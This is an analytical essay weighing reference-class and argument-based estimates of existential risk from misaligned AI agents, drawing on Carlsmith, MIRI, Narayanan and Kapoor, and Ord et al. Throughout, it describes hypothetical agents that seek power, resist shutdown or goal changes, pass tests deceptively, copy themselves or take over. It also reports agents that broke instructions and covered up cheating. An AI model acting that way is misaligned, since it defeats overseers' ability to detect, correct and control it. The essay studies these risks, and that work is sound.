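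A small weight on an alarming class can therefore largely determine the estimate, so even someone who thinks the species comparison is probably wrong cannot ignore it. A small weight on a reassuring class has much less effect. If the estimate starts from the species figure alone, moving 20% of the weight to a class with no risk lowers it by only a fifth.

This arithmetic is right if each weight is the probability that the class is the correct guide. If you are 80% sure that a mushroom is harmless, most of your risk in eating it comes from the other 20%. But the method is easy to abuse. Anyone who invents a class in which disaster always happens and gives it a weight of 5% will get a risk of at least 5%, so the weight given to a class needs as much defence as the frequency of disaster within it. The species class, unlike an invented one, consists of real extinctions, so the argument is about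 whether they are relevant.

Freitas-Groff also reports the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer for combining several people's estimates. It raises each class's odds to the power of the class's weight, then multiplies the results. With the sceptic's weights it gives about 0.02%, nearly 60 times lower than the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low figures, as the ordinary mean is to high ones. A single class with a risk of zero would make the whole result zero, so he replaces any zero with the next-lowest figure.

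His overall average for extinction is about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on which of these methods he uses. In both cases he gives the most weight to new species, then to known threats, and far less to everything else. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control, should lie between his range for extinction by 2070 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6) and his range for the share of resources that AGI would control (5% to 60%).

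He concludes that reference classes give a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation, though most of them don't make doom more likely than not. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% must get most of that confidence from another source, such as a detailed argument about how AI agents behave.

### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this way of reasoning years earlier, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that the outside view works for homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. A new essay is much like the many that came before it, so it makes sense to predict one day without further argument.

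Yudkowsky denies that anyone has a comparable barrel of past cases for self-improving AI, and the classes people had proposed by then support his view. One commenter had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%. Robin Hanson had grouped it with sudden increases in the rate of growth, of which he listed four (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), and inferred that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky's own candidate was a class containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking foolish. He calls this exchange of classes "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the class that fits the outcome.

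Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes rather than compare AI with past cases, and he accepts that the resulting predictions will be vague. If applied consistently, this approach also rules out the species comparison, and he himself says that the arrival of self-improving AI is not the same as the arrival of human intelligence.

Yudkowsky objects most to using a reference class to end an argument. Hanson had written that people tend to depart from the outside view in order to show off inside knowledge, which makes any further argument look like vanity. In the comments, Hanson called this charge unfair. He wrote that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that warning that a kind of argument tends to be weak is different from trying to stop the conversation. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to stop the conversation but insisted that he had done so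 in this post. Hanson also asked him to look at the track record of people who reason from abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a fair request, because reasoning about causes can go wrong too, and people who do it instead of using reference classes still have a track record.

In *The Outside View isn't magic*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questions whether reasoning from past cases is separate from reasoning about the specifics of a new one. To forecast how long a project will take, he writes, you compare it with projects that have a similar budget, staff and incentives, much as a statistician picks the variables for a regression. Picking those features is already a judgement about what makes projects late. Similarly, someone who says that AI belongs with past technologies is making a claim about which features of AI will determine how it turns out.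 That claim may be correct, but it needs the same kind of defence as the opposing claim that what matters is whether a system pursues goals.

Armstrong also distrusts patterns that rest on a few unconnected cases. He thinks farming and industry have separate, local explanations, so a curve that fits both is probably a coincidence. A reader disagreed, suggesting that several of the transitions might share a cause in changes to how innovations spread.

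Freitas-Groff agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a conversation rather than end it, but he finds the complaint about "reference class tennis" informative rather than very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their frequencies suggests a reasonable range, and that comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a good defence of consulting many classes, but it doesn't support citing one class and treating its frequency as the prior.

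An exchange in January 2026 shows how easily that happens. *IABIED Book Review* discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The reviewer had trouble reconciling the book with its critics. The review originally concluded with an "outside view" that treated advanced AI as another powerful technology like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. A reader objected that the reviewer was "simply picking a particular reference class", or really just an analogy, and calling it the outside view. The reviewer replied that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the post and had tried to find a middle ground, in which AI is risky but won't end the world.

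The reader had a point. Three technologies with no count of outcomes don't give a frequency, and calling them "the outside view" made one side's comparison sound neutral. Using that label for the extinction of the mammoths would be no better. The reviewer also picked the class because its answer falls between two camps, which means the reviewer looked at the answer before choosing the class.

The review also describes a similar dispute about how AI systems acquire goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring and produced people who use contraception. Critics reply that training is more like a person learning values over a lifetime, because it adjusts a network's connections directly, while evolution could only adjust genes. Either comparison may be helpful, but each rests on one case, so we can't estimate from either how often training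 goes wrong.

### Putting both classes to the same tests

The advice from Lovallo, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Kokotajlo suggests that a good reference class should have many cases, that they should be chosen before the answer is known, and that the same causes should be at work in the old cases and the new one. Neither "technology" nor "new species" easily meets these criteria.

Technology offers the larger sample. Freitas-Groff lists 81 threatening inventions, or nine if similar ones are grouped. The species class should be measured by the number of newcomers. Counting the many animals that died out makes it look larger than it is, like counting the passengers on one crashed plane to find out how often planes crash. The megafauna provide one case, or a handful if the arrival of humans on each continent counts as a separate test. Invasive mammals are a bigger sample than the megafauna, with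 much milder results.

People who compare AI with past technologies or with more intelligent species choose those classes already knowing the outcomes, such as technology's good record and the extinction of the mammoths. A partial remedy is to name the relevant feature first and then include every case that has it. If the feature is being more intelligent than neighbouring species, the class must include the apes that did no harm, which lowers the average harm. If the feature is being an invention that could plausibly end the world, the class must include nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and it is too early to count those as safe.

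The hardest test for a comparison class is whether the same causes operate in its members and in AI. AI is literally a technology and only figuratively a species, but literal membership in a class does not guarantee that the class is a good guide. Alfred was a member of the rodeo crowd, and that was a poor guide to whether he had paid. The species class has a serious gap, because no animal that humans displaced had any influence on what humans were like. If design is what matters, the nearest biological cases are dogs and cattle, which people bred to suit themselves. These cases are reassuring, but none of the animals is cleverer than its breeder. The ideal class would consist of agents that outdo their designers in every area, and it has no members.

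How far the good record of past technologies applies to AI depends on why the record is good. Armstrong uses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to show that knowing why a pattern holds helps us see where it stops. Factory managers rewarded for the number of shoes they make will find ways to inflate the number. A central bank can safely target GDP, however, because no shoe factory gains anything by faking its sales to shift a national total. The law applies only where people can game the measure. Similarly, if inventions turned out well largely because people noticed the harm and changed the product, as they did with CFCs, the record is a good guide to AI agents only as far as people can notice when an agent goes wrong and still correct it.

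## Whether the reasons technology went well apply to AI agents

A good record supports a forecast only while whatever produced it still operates. For technology, the usual explanation of the record has five parts:

- Failures are visible. Someone notices the explosion, the crash or the sick workers.
- People can correct errors by redesigning a product or withdrawing it.
- Adoption is slow, so problems appear while few people depend on the technology.
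- Buyers want safe products and desert companies with a bad name.
- Law and liability respond, and make companies pay for harm they would otherwise leave to others.

These causes depend on each other, because buyers and courts can't react to a failure that stays hidden. The cancer caused by asbestos takes decades to appear, so for a long time most customers had little reason to avoid the material and courts saw few victims.

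Two works from 2025 argue the opposing positions most fully. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that the reasons past technologies went well still apply to AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that those reasons do not apply to AI much more capable than people. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same case more briefly in *The Problem*, an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, which Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed.

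### How training could produce an unintended goal

To make a neural network, developers choose a learning algorithm and a measure of success. The algorithm makes many small adjustments to the network's internal values, in whatever direction raises the score. MIRI describes this as growing an AI system instead of designing it. The network can work very well even though no engineer can explain why it makes a particular choice.

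As with the bug-fixing agent, the score depends only on behaviour, so training cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation it covers. MIRI compares the result to the liking for sweet and fatty food that evolution gave humans, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar substitute goals, which lead to the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but to different behaviour later.

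MIRI distinguishes choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue ("outer alignment") from getting any chosen goal into the system ("inner alignment"). It regards both as unsolved and the second as more basic, since in its view developers can't yet give a system even a badly chosen goal. The main technique for shaping today's systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. This rewards flattery as well as accuracy, and MIRI argues that it stops working when the work is too hard for the raters to judge.

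The comparison with evolution leaves out that developers can look at the result and train the system again. The point about behaviour is stronger, but it shows only that training can produce a wrong goal, not how often it does. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that some methods are prone to problems, especially rewarding a system for a single objective over a long period. They mention a boat-racing agent that learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they expect agents built this way to be more likely to be useless than dangerous in the real world.

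### Why the wrong goal could lead to a struggle for control

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a system running an electricity grid that, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers could change the system and it would not resist. Carlsmith worries about agents that also seek power, by which he means whatever helps with a wide range of objectives, such as money, computing capacity or influence.

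The kind of agent he has in mind makes plans using a model of the world. More resources and options make almost any objective easier to reach, so if the model is accurate enough to represent this, the agent will tend to favor plans that involve gaining power unless something in its objectives or training rules them out. It need not value power for its own sake. MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, and so is a person about to switch the system off or give it a different goal, because either action would make the ball less likely to reach the top.

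The instrumental convergence argument is the main reason to think AI agents differ from earlier hazards. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up.

Many intelligent people show no great interest in power, which is one objection to the claim that capable AI agents would seek it. Carlsmith replies that people's lack of interest has a lot to do with their circumstances. Few people find it worthwhile to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, how an agent with the wrong goal behaves will depend on how easily it can get power, and a system far more capable than the people around it might get it very easily.

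Another objection is that evolution selected humans for seeking power, whereas developers can train AI systems not to. Carlsmith takes this more seriously. Training will penalise any power-seeking that people can see, and it might produce agents that never consider such plans, even if their goals are wrong in other ways. He thinks this is possible but delicate, since the agent would have to overlook, every time, plans that would help it according to its own model of the world. He also says instrumental convergence is one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead, because "planning" and "objectives" may be less precise concepts than the argument needs.

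### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the worry into a chain of claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build agents that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
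| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than agents that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power in such ways, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in all) | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
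| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

The causes of technology's good record matter most in the fifth premise. Carlsmith gives a 60% chance that people would stop misaligned agents from taking over, even after the agents had done a trillion dollars of damage. He expects frightening failures to lead to recalls, regulations and perhaps international bans, and notes that people have held back from technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have held back human cloning. His original total would rise to about 13% if correction were certain to fail, and fall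 to about 1.3% if it had a 90% chance of success. Someone who accepts every step of the argument about goals and power can therefore still be reassured, mostly by people's ability to correct mistakes.

Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and warns that he is assigning rough probabilities to loosely defined claims in an argument with several steps. He also describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry", one of many ways AI could go badly, alongside many ways it could go well. An argument this specific can fail at any step, but a catastrophe could also happen in a way it doesn't cover.

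### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to matter as much. They use the word to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as a causal chain: growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they hope to give the systems the right goals instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting what AI systems can do in the world. A September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains that many of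 these limits are, and should be, outside the AI system, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide adds that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two other technology optimists, both long-standing critics of environmental alarm, also write that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the plausible remedies are less sweeping. They accept that AI agents can do terrible damage, but see them as powerful tools.

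### Would people notice a failure?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the diagnosis it was meant to provide. The flaw got through testing but showed up in use, as flaws in past technologies usually have. It showed up because the tool had no way of behaving better when people were checking it.

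An agent that understands its situation might behave differently when it is being tested. MIRI argues that you can't learn whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to behave well for as long as people could stop it, so passing a test is very weak evidence that it has the intended goal. If an agent with the intended goal passes 99% of the time and a patient misaligned one passes 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. MIRI adds that training against suspicious reasoning may remove only the kind that developers can detect.

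Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations extend trust in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it make important decisions. This answers the fear of an over-literal machine well, but it is a poor answer to the fear of an agent that passes the early stages because passing them serves its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor deal with that case separately, calling deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers can examine a system's internals, that AI can help detect deception as well as commit it, and that further defences can protect anything vital from the system.

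MIRI is much less hopeful that developers can detect bad behaviour by looking inside a system. It argues that the abilities that would make a system dangerous are the same ones that make it useful, so there is no separate part for bad behaviour that developers could monitor. It quotes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that the field was far from understanding how these networks work. Neither side shows whether detection will improve faster than deception, though the answer matters a great deal.

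One strong point for the optimists is that agents will probably deceive clumsily before they deceive well, so people should catch some of them. Breakthrough Journal mentions recent agents that broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, all of which came to light. MIRI had predicted early incompetence of this kind and warns against taking comfort from it. We can't infer from the agents people catch how many they missed. Still, visible, survivable failures are what the record of earlier technologies would lead us to expect, and they give people a chance to learn.

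### Could they still correct it?

Noticing a fault is only useful if someone can fix it. An agent with the wrong goal might copy itself to other computers, hide what it is doing or make people depend on it, all of which Carlsmith lists as forms power-seeking could take.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a long list of controls, most of them borrowed from other kinds of engineering. The rule of "least privilege" gives each program only the access it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and fail-safes return it to a harmless state when it malfunctions. Designers can also make important actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. None of these controls requires knowing the agent's goal, so they offer an alternative to solving the problem MIRI thinks nobody can solve soon.

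Banks already rely on similar controls, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment, and these work well although banks can't read their employees' minds. But bank auditors are about as capable as the clerks they check, and it is harder to say whether such controls would hold against agents much more capable than their supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid this question by denying that AI will become that much more capable. They argue that AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they don't expect AI alone to be meaningfully better outside a few areas such as chess, where speed is decisive. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, rejects both this view of superintelligence and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

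MIRI's most important claim is that the first serious failure could also be the last. Early aeroplanes crashed, engineers studied the wreckage, and later aeroplanes were safer. MIRI accepts that developers also get today's AI systems to work by failing repeatedly and learning from it. But it argues that a method for aligning superintelligence gets its first real test when a system could take over, and if the method fails then, nobody is left to improve it. Tests on weaker systems help only if the methods that work on them also work on systems that could take over.

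This depends on a takeover being possible. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to about two centuries of thought a week. It concedes that thinking faster does not speed up everything. Experiments and construction take time, but MIRI expects a very capable system to find ways of shortening these delays, such as working with tiny machines or microorganisms. Narayanan and Kapoor think delays of this kind limit the speed of almost everything that matters. Both sides accept that the delays are real, but they disagree about how much protection the delays give.

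Carlsmith's view is in between. He expects correction to work for a while, with people containing increasingly severe failures. But he says it could stop working if capabilities advance too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if agents behave well until long after deployment, when some other disruption gives them a better chance to misbehave.

### Slow adoption

The historical evidence for slow adoption is good. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they made much difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted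 for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption has since been much faster in some fields, notably software and AI development. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt. The AI industry is an important exception to slow adoption because a misaligned agent that helps build its successors is unusually well placed to do harm.

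Slow adoption offers limited protection against agents. In their May 2026 newsletter essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can use a technology to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They are writing about human attackers, but the same is true of an agent that has escaped control. Their case for safety from misuse therefore rests on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on making society more resilient. They had already said in the 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments are mostly separate, so a reader could accept one without the other.

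The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the original argument moves too easily from gradual effects to continuity with the past, since effects can be gradual at first and then speed up. Narayanan now allows for something like this. The 2025 guide said the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, but in his July 2026 talk he called it correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as an example. He isn't very worried about it. But anyone who expects that discontinuity can now agree with him about the present without drawing any conclusion about what comes after it.

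### What buyers will pay for

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. A company whose agent keeps deleting its customers' files, for example, will soon lose those customers. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious, had the best safety results and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. These are only a few companies in one industry, but the mechanism is plausible.

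They also give a counterexample. People have blamed social media's recommendation algorithms for many social ills, yet competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on such algorithms more. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difference is that a crash is easy to attribute to the company whose car it was, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media has done.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks how civilisation can supply enough safety to match the power that science keeps creating. Nielsen, who once worked on AI and came to doubt that he should, thinks people pay too much attention to whether AI will escape control, because an entirely obedient system could be just as destructive if it gave enough power to a dictator or a doomsday cult. He fears that research will one day turn up "recipes for ruin", cheap and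 simple methods that would let a small group devastate humanity, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

Nielsen's example of the obedient system shows that a market can be expected to supply only some kinds of safety. Buyers will pay for a system that does what they ask. They have much less reason to pay for protecting everyone else from what they ask it to do, so this protection has to come from outside the market.

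A hidden tendency to seek power is harder for the market to remove. Buyers would prefer an agent without one, but they can't tell which agents have it, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who hadn't bought an agent. So the market should be good at removing everyday misbehaviour but bad at removing misbehaviour that appears only in situations that haven't come up yet. Competition may make this worse because, as Carlsmith notes, careful developers will be at a disadvantage against careless ones if the safer method is more expensive or produces a less capable system.

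### Law and liability

Governments have often intervened where markets failed. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing, and argue that this ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of that neglect. They also give a more recent example. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

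In most such cases the harm came first. That is tolerable when a boiler explodes, but liability can't deter a company that would not survive the accident, and it can't compensate anyone if everyone is dead. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a company might be so large that its failure would cause civilisation to collapse. Their answer is to prevent that much power from gathering in one place. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although ordinary liability does little to constrain armed forces that buy AI.

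They agree that regulation is slow. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on *New York Times* reporting, describes governments that were mostly still debating and drafting in September 2026, while AI companies and outside researchers investigated tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. But OpenAI had paused training twice since July, so it had made some correction without waiting for a law.

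MIRI also thinks law can help. It wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to find and shut down the most advanced AI projects, and to ban superintelligence until scientists agree on how to build it safely. It objects to waiting for a disaster before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on who may build powerful AI because they think such restrictions concentrate power and make society less resilient. Both positions depend on law working, but MIRI's requires it to work before a disaster, which it has done less often.

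### Which causes are in dispute

The two sides agree on much about ordinary AI products. Developers find and fix faults, customers reject unreliable products, and governments can regulate visible harms. MIRI's argument does not imply that AI will be worse than earlier technologies in these respects. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely and that leading systems have already shown some deception.

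Narayanan and Kapoor don't rest their case for safety on the speed of adoption, so the dispute over that speed matters less than it seems to. The serious disagreement is over whether people can notice and correct the failures of agents more capable than themselves. How much buyers and courts can help also largely depends on this, because they can respond only to failures that someone has noticed.

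The underlying disagreement is about how far AI can surpass the people who supervise it. MIRI points to Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading because few real tasks reward rapid calculation as much. If they are right, supervising AI agents will resemble supervising talented employees, and the record of past technologies is a fair guide. If MIRI is right, no past technology put its makers in a comparable position.

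An AI failure would have to be both hidden and irreversible to get past everything that made earlier technologies go well. The harm from asbestos stayed hidden for decades, but people survived to ban it in many countries. An AI takeover could be irreversible, but people could still prevent it if enough clumsy attempts came first and they acted on them. The pessimistic case therefore holds only if agents give no adequate warning or people ignore the warnings they get, and if nobody can then recover from the first major failure.

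## How far an argument should move the prior

Suppose someone relies on the record of technology and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned agents at 1%. They then read the case for the danger, can't find a mistake in it, and wonder how far to move. The odds formula can answer this if they treat the argument as a piece of evidence. What they have learned is that an argument this good exists, so they need to compare how probable that would be in each case:

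likelihood ratio = (chance that so good an argument would exist if the danger were real) ÷ (chance that it would exist if the danger were not real)

A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which gives these results:

| Likelihood ratio of the argument | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 99 | about 3% |
| 10 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 100 | 100 to 99 | about 50% |

Going from 1% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. The numerator can't be more than 1, so a ratio that large is possible only if fewer than one in 1,900 false dangers would have so good an argument behind them. Most of the dispute about an argument's strength is therefore about the denominator, which is how easily people can make a persuasive case for something untrue.

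### The effect of searching for arguments

How far a persuasive argument for a danger should move the prior depends partly on how many people have tried to make one. Suppose each person who tries has a 10% chance of succeeding if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. If only one person has tried, the likelihood ratio is 10, because a persuasive argument is 10 times as likely if the danger is real. If 100 people have tried independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed if the danger is real, but there is also a 63% chance that at least one will if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, which raises a prior of 1% only to 1.6%.

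Clever people have been looking for arguments for AI risk for more than twenty years, so the existence of a good one is weaker evidence than it would be if somebody had stumbled on it. The same applies to reassuring arguments, because a company with a product to sell can pay many clever people to look for reasons to think it safe.

Readers could recover much of the lost information if they also saw the failed attempts. In the example, someone who saw all 100 attempts and found ten persuasive would have evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 million, because a false danger would typically produce only one persuasive attempt. But people publish and recommend the attempts that worked, and a reader rarely knows how many others there were.

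Listeners also select themselves. Suppose an argument has five steps, 80% of those who hear each step accept it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Only about a third of the audience is persuaded, but 80% of those who heard the last step are. Believers will notice that most people who know the whole argument agree with it, and that each sceptic's objection looks wrong to most people who have considered that step. Both observations would be true even if the conclusion were false, so agreement among people who have studied a long argument is weaker evidence than it looks.

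### Arguments that share a premise

The ratios for two arguments can be multiplied only if the arguments are independent, meaning that, whether or not the danger is real, meeting one makes you no more likely to meet the other. Two independent arguments with a ratio of 10 each give a combined ratio of 100, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 50%. If the arguments aren't independent, you have to work out the second one's ratio assuming you have already heard the first. That ratio is close to 1 if anyone who thought of the first argument would also have thought of the second.

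Several of the arguments about AI agents overlap because they depend heavily on the same premise, that training produces systems with stable goals. These arguments are the comparison with evolution, the claim that power helps with almost any goal, and the worry that an agent would behave well until it was safe not to. If the premise is false, all three lose most of their force. Sceptics also cite overlapping reasons for calm: the clean record of past inventions, the history of false alarms and the low estimates of many forecasters. Forecasters who give low estimates have often based them on that record.

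### Strong evidence in everyday life

A single argument or report can sometimes justify a very large update. Mark Xu (2021) gives a simple example in *Strong Evidence is Common*. Someone asked Xu's name, and Xu answered. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are generously 1 to a million, yet the listener would probably then have bet at 20 to 1 that the name was on Xu's driving licence. Those two words therefore supplied a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Xu adds that reading on Wikipedia which city is a country's capital, or hearing someone say that they can juggle, is also very strong evidence. People who work through the formula may be biased towards middling numbers, because a ratio in the millions looks absurd when written down.

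The ratio is so large because people with other names hardly ever say they are called Mark Xu. This condition fails in *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody written in reply, where the narrator is asked "are you evil?" and says no. Evil people would say no as well, so the answer has a ratio of less than 2.

Some arguments should move the prior a long way, and others should barely move it. A computer-checked mathematical proof has an enormous likelihood ratio, because false statements almost never have such proofs. A defence lawyer's closing speech has a ratio near 1, because the lawyer would have made a speech for a guilty client too. The case for misaligned agents falls somewhere between these. Critics can examine its steps one by one, but it also relies on concepts such as "goal" and "planning" that people apply to neural networks in different ways. Xu's point rules out a general policy of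 never moving far from the prior, but it doesn't show that this argument deserves a large ratio.

In a reply to Xu, Marcello Herreshoff suggested that very large ratios mostly lift an improbable claim to the point where it is worth considering, and that going from there to near certainty is much harder. If one person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, checking licences could never make you more than 99.9% sure of someone's name. Similarly, an argument about AI might quite easily raise the probability of a scenario nobody had thought of from one in a million to 1%, but be unable to raise it from 1% to 90%.

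Another commenter borrowed the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy", meaning that they have a reasonably likely alternative explanation. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe someone who reports dealing an ordinary-looking order, while if they report dealing every card in perfect sequence, we suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill's own example is the claim that we live at an extremely special time. The claim that AI will break the pattern of all earlier technologies is similar, and a sceptic can explain it by saying that people in many periods have thought their own time exceptional. The strength of that explanation depends on how often people have made such claims and how good their reasons were.

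In the same discussion, the data scientist Satvik Beri said that people become underconfident when they round strong evidence down to reasonable-looking odds, and overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

A likelihood ratio treats an argument as a single piece of evidence. Another approach is to adjust the argument's forecast for the chance that the argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) developed this approach for scientific reports on unlikely disasters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but a reader wants P(X), the overall probability of X.

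Either the argument is sound or it isn't, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is P(X|A) × P(A). The chance that it is unsound and the catastrophe happens is P(X|not A) × P(not A). These possibilities can't both occur and they cover everything, so we add them:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The term P(X|not A) is the probability you would give the catastrophe if you learned that the argument had failed. It is usually not zero, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

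Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and the fallback estimate if it does is also one in 1,000. The corrected risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The formula matters most for extreme forecasts like this one, because the same correction would barely change a forecast of 10%.

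Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Hospital staff get the size of a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year, but took about 30 steps to get there. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole would have a 0.3% chance, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had neglected survivorship bias. (Once they had corrected for it, they arrived at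 an even lower risk.)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts that must judge such experiments. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge can learn very little from the exact size of that number, because the chance that some assumption behind it is wrong must be far greater.

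The correction can lower a forecast as well as raise it. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion. His own confidence would be significantly lower, because the model could be wrong. Applied to AI, with invented numbers, the formula works against both a confident pessimist and a confident optimist:

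| | Forecast if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument that misaligned agents would cause a catastrophe | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Argument from base rates that they would not | 0.1% | 90% | 20% | 2.1% |

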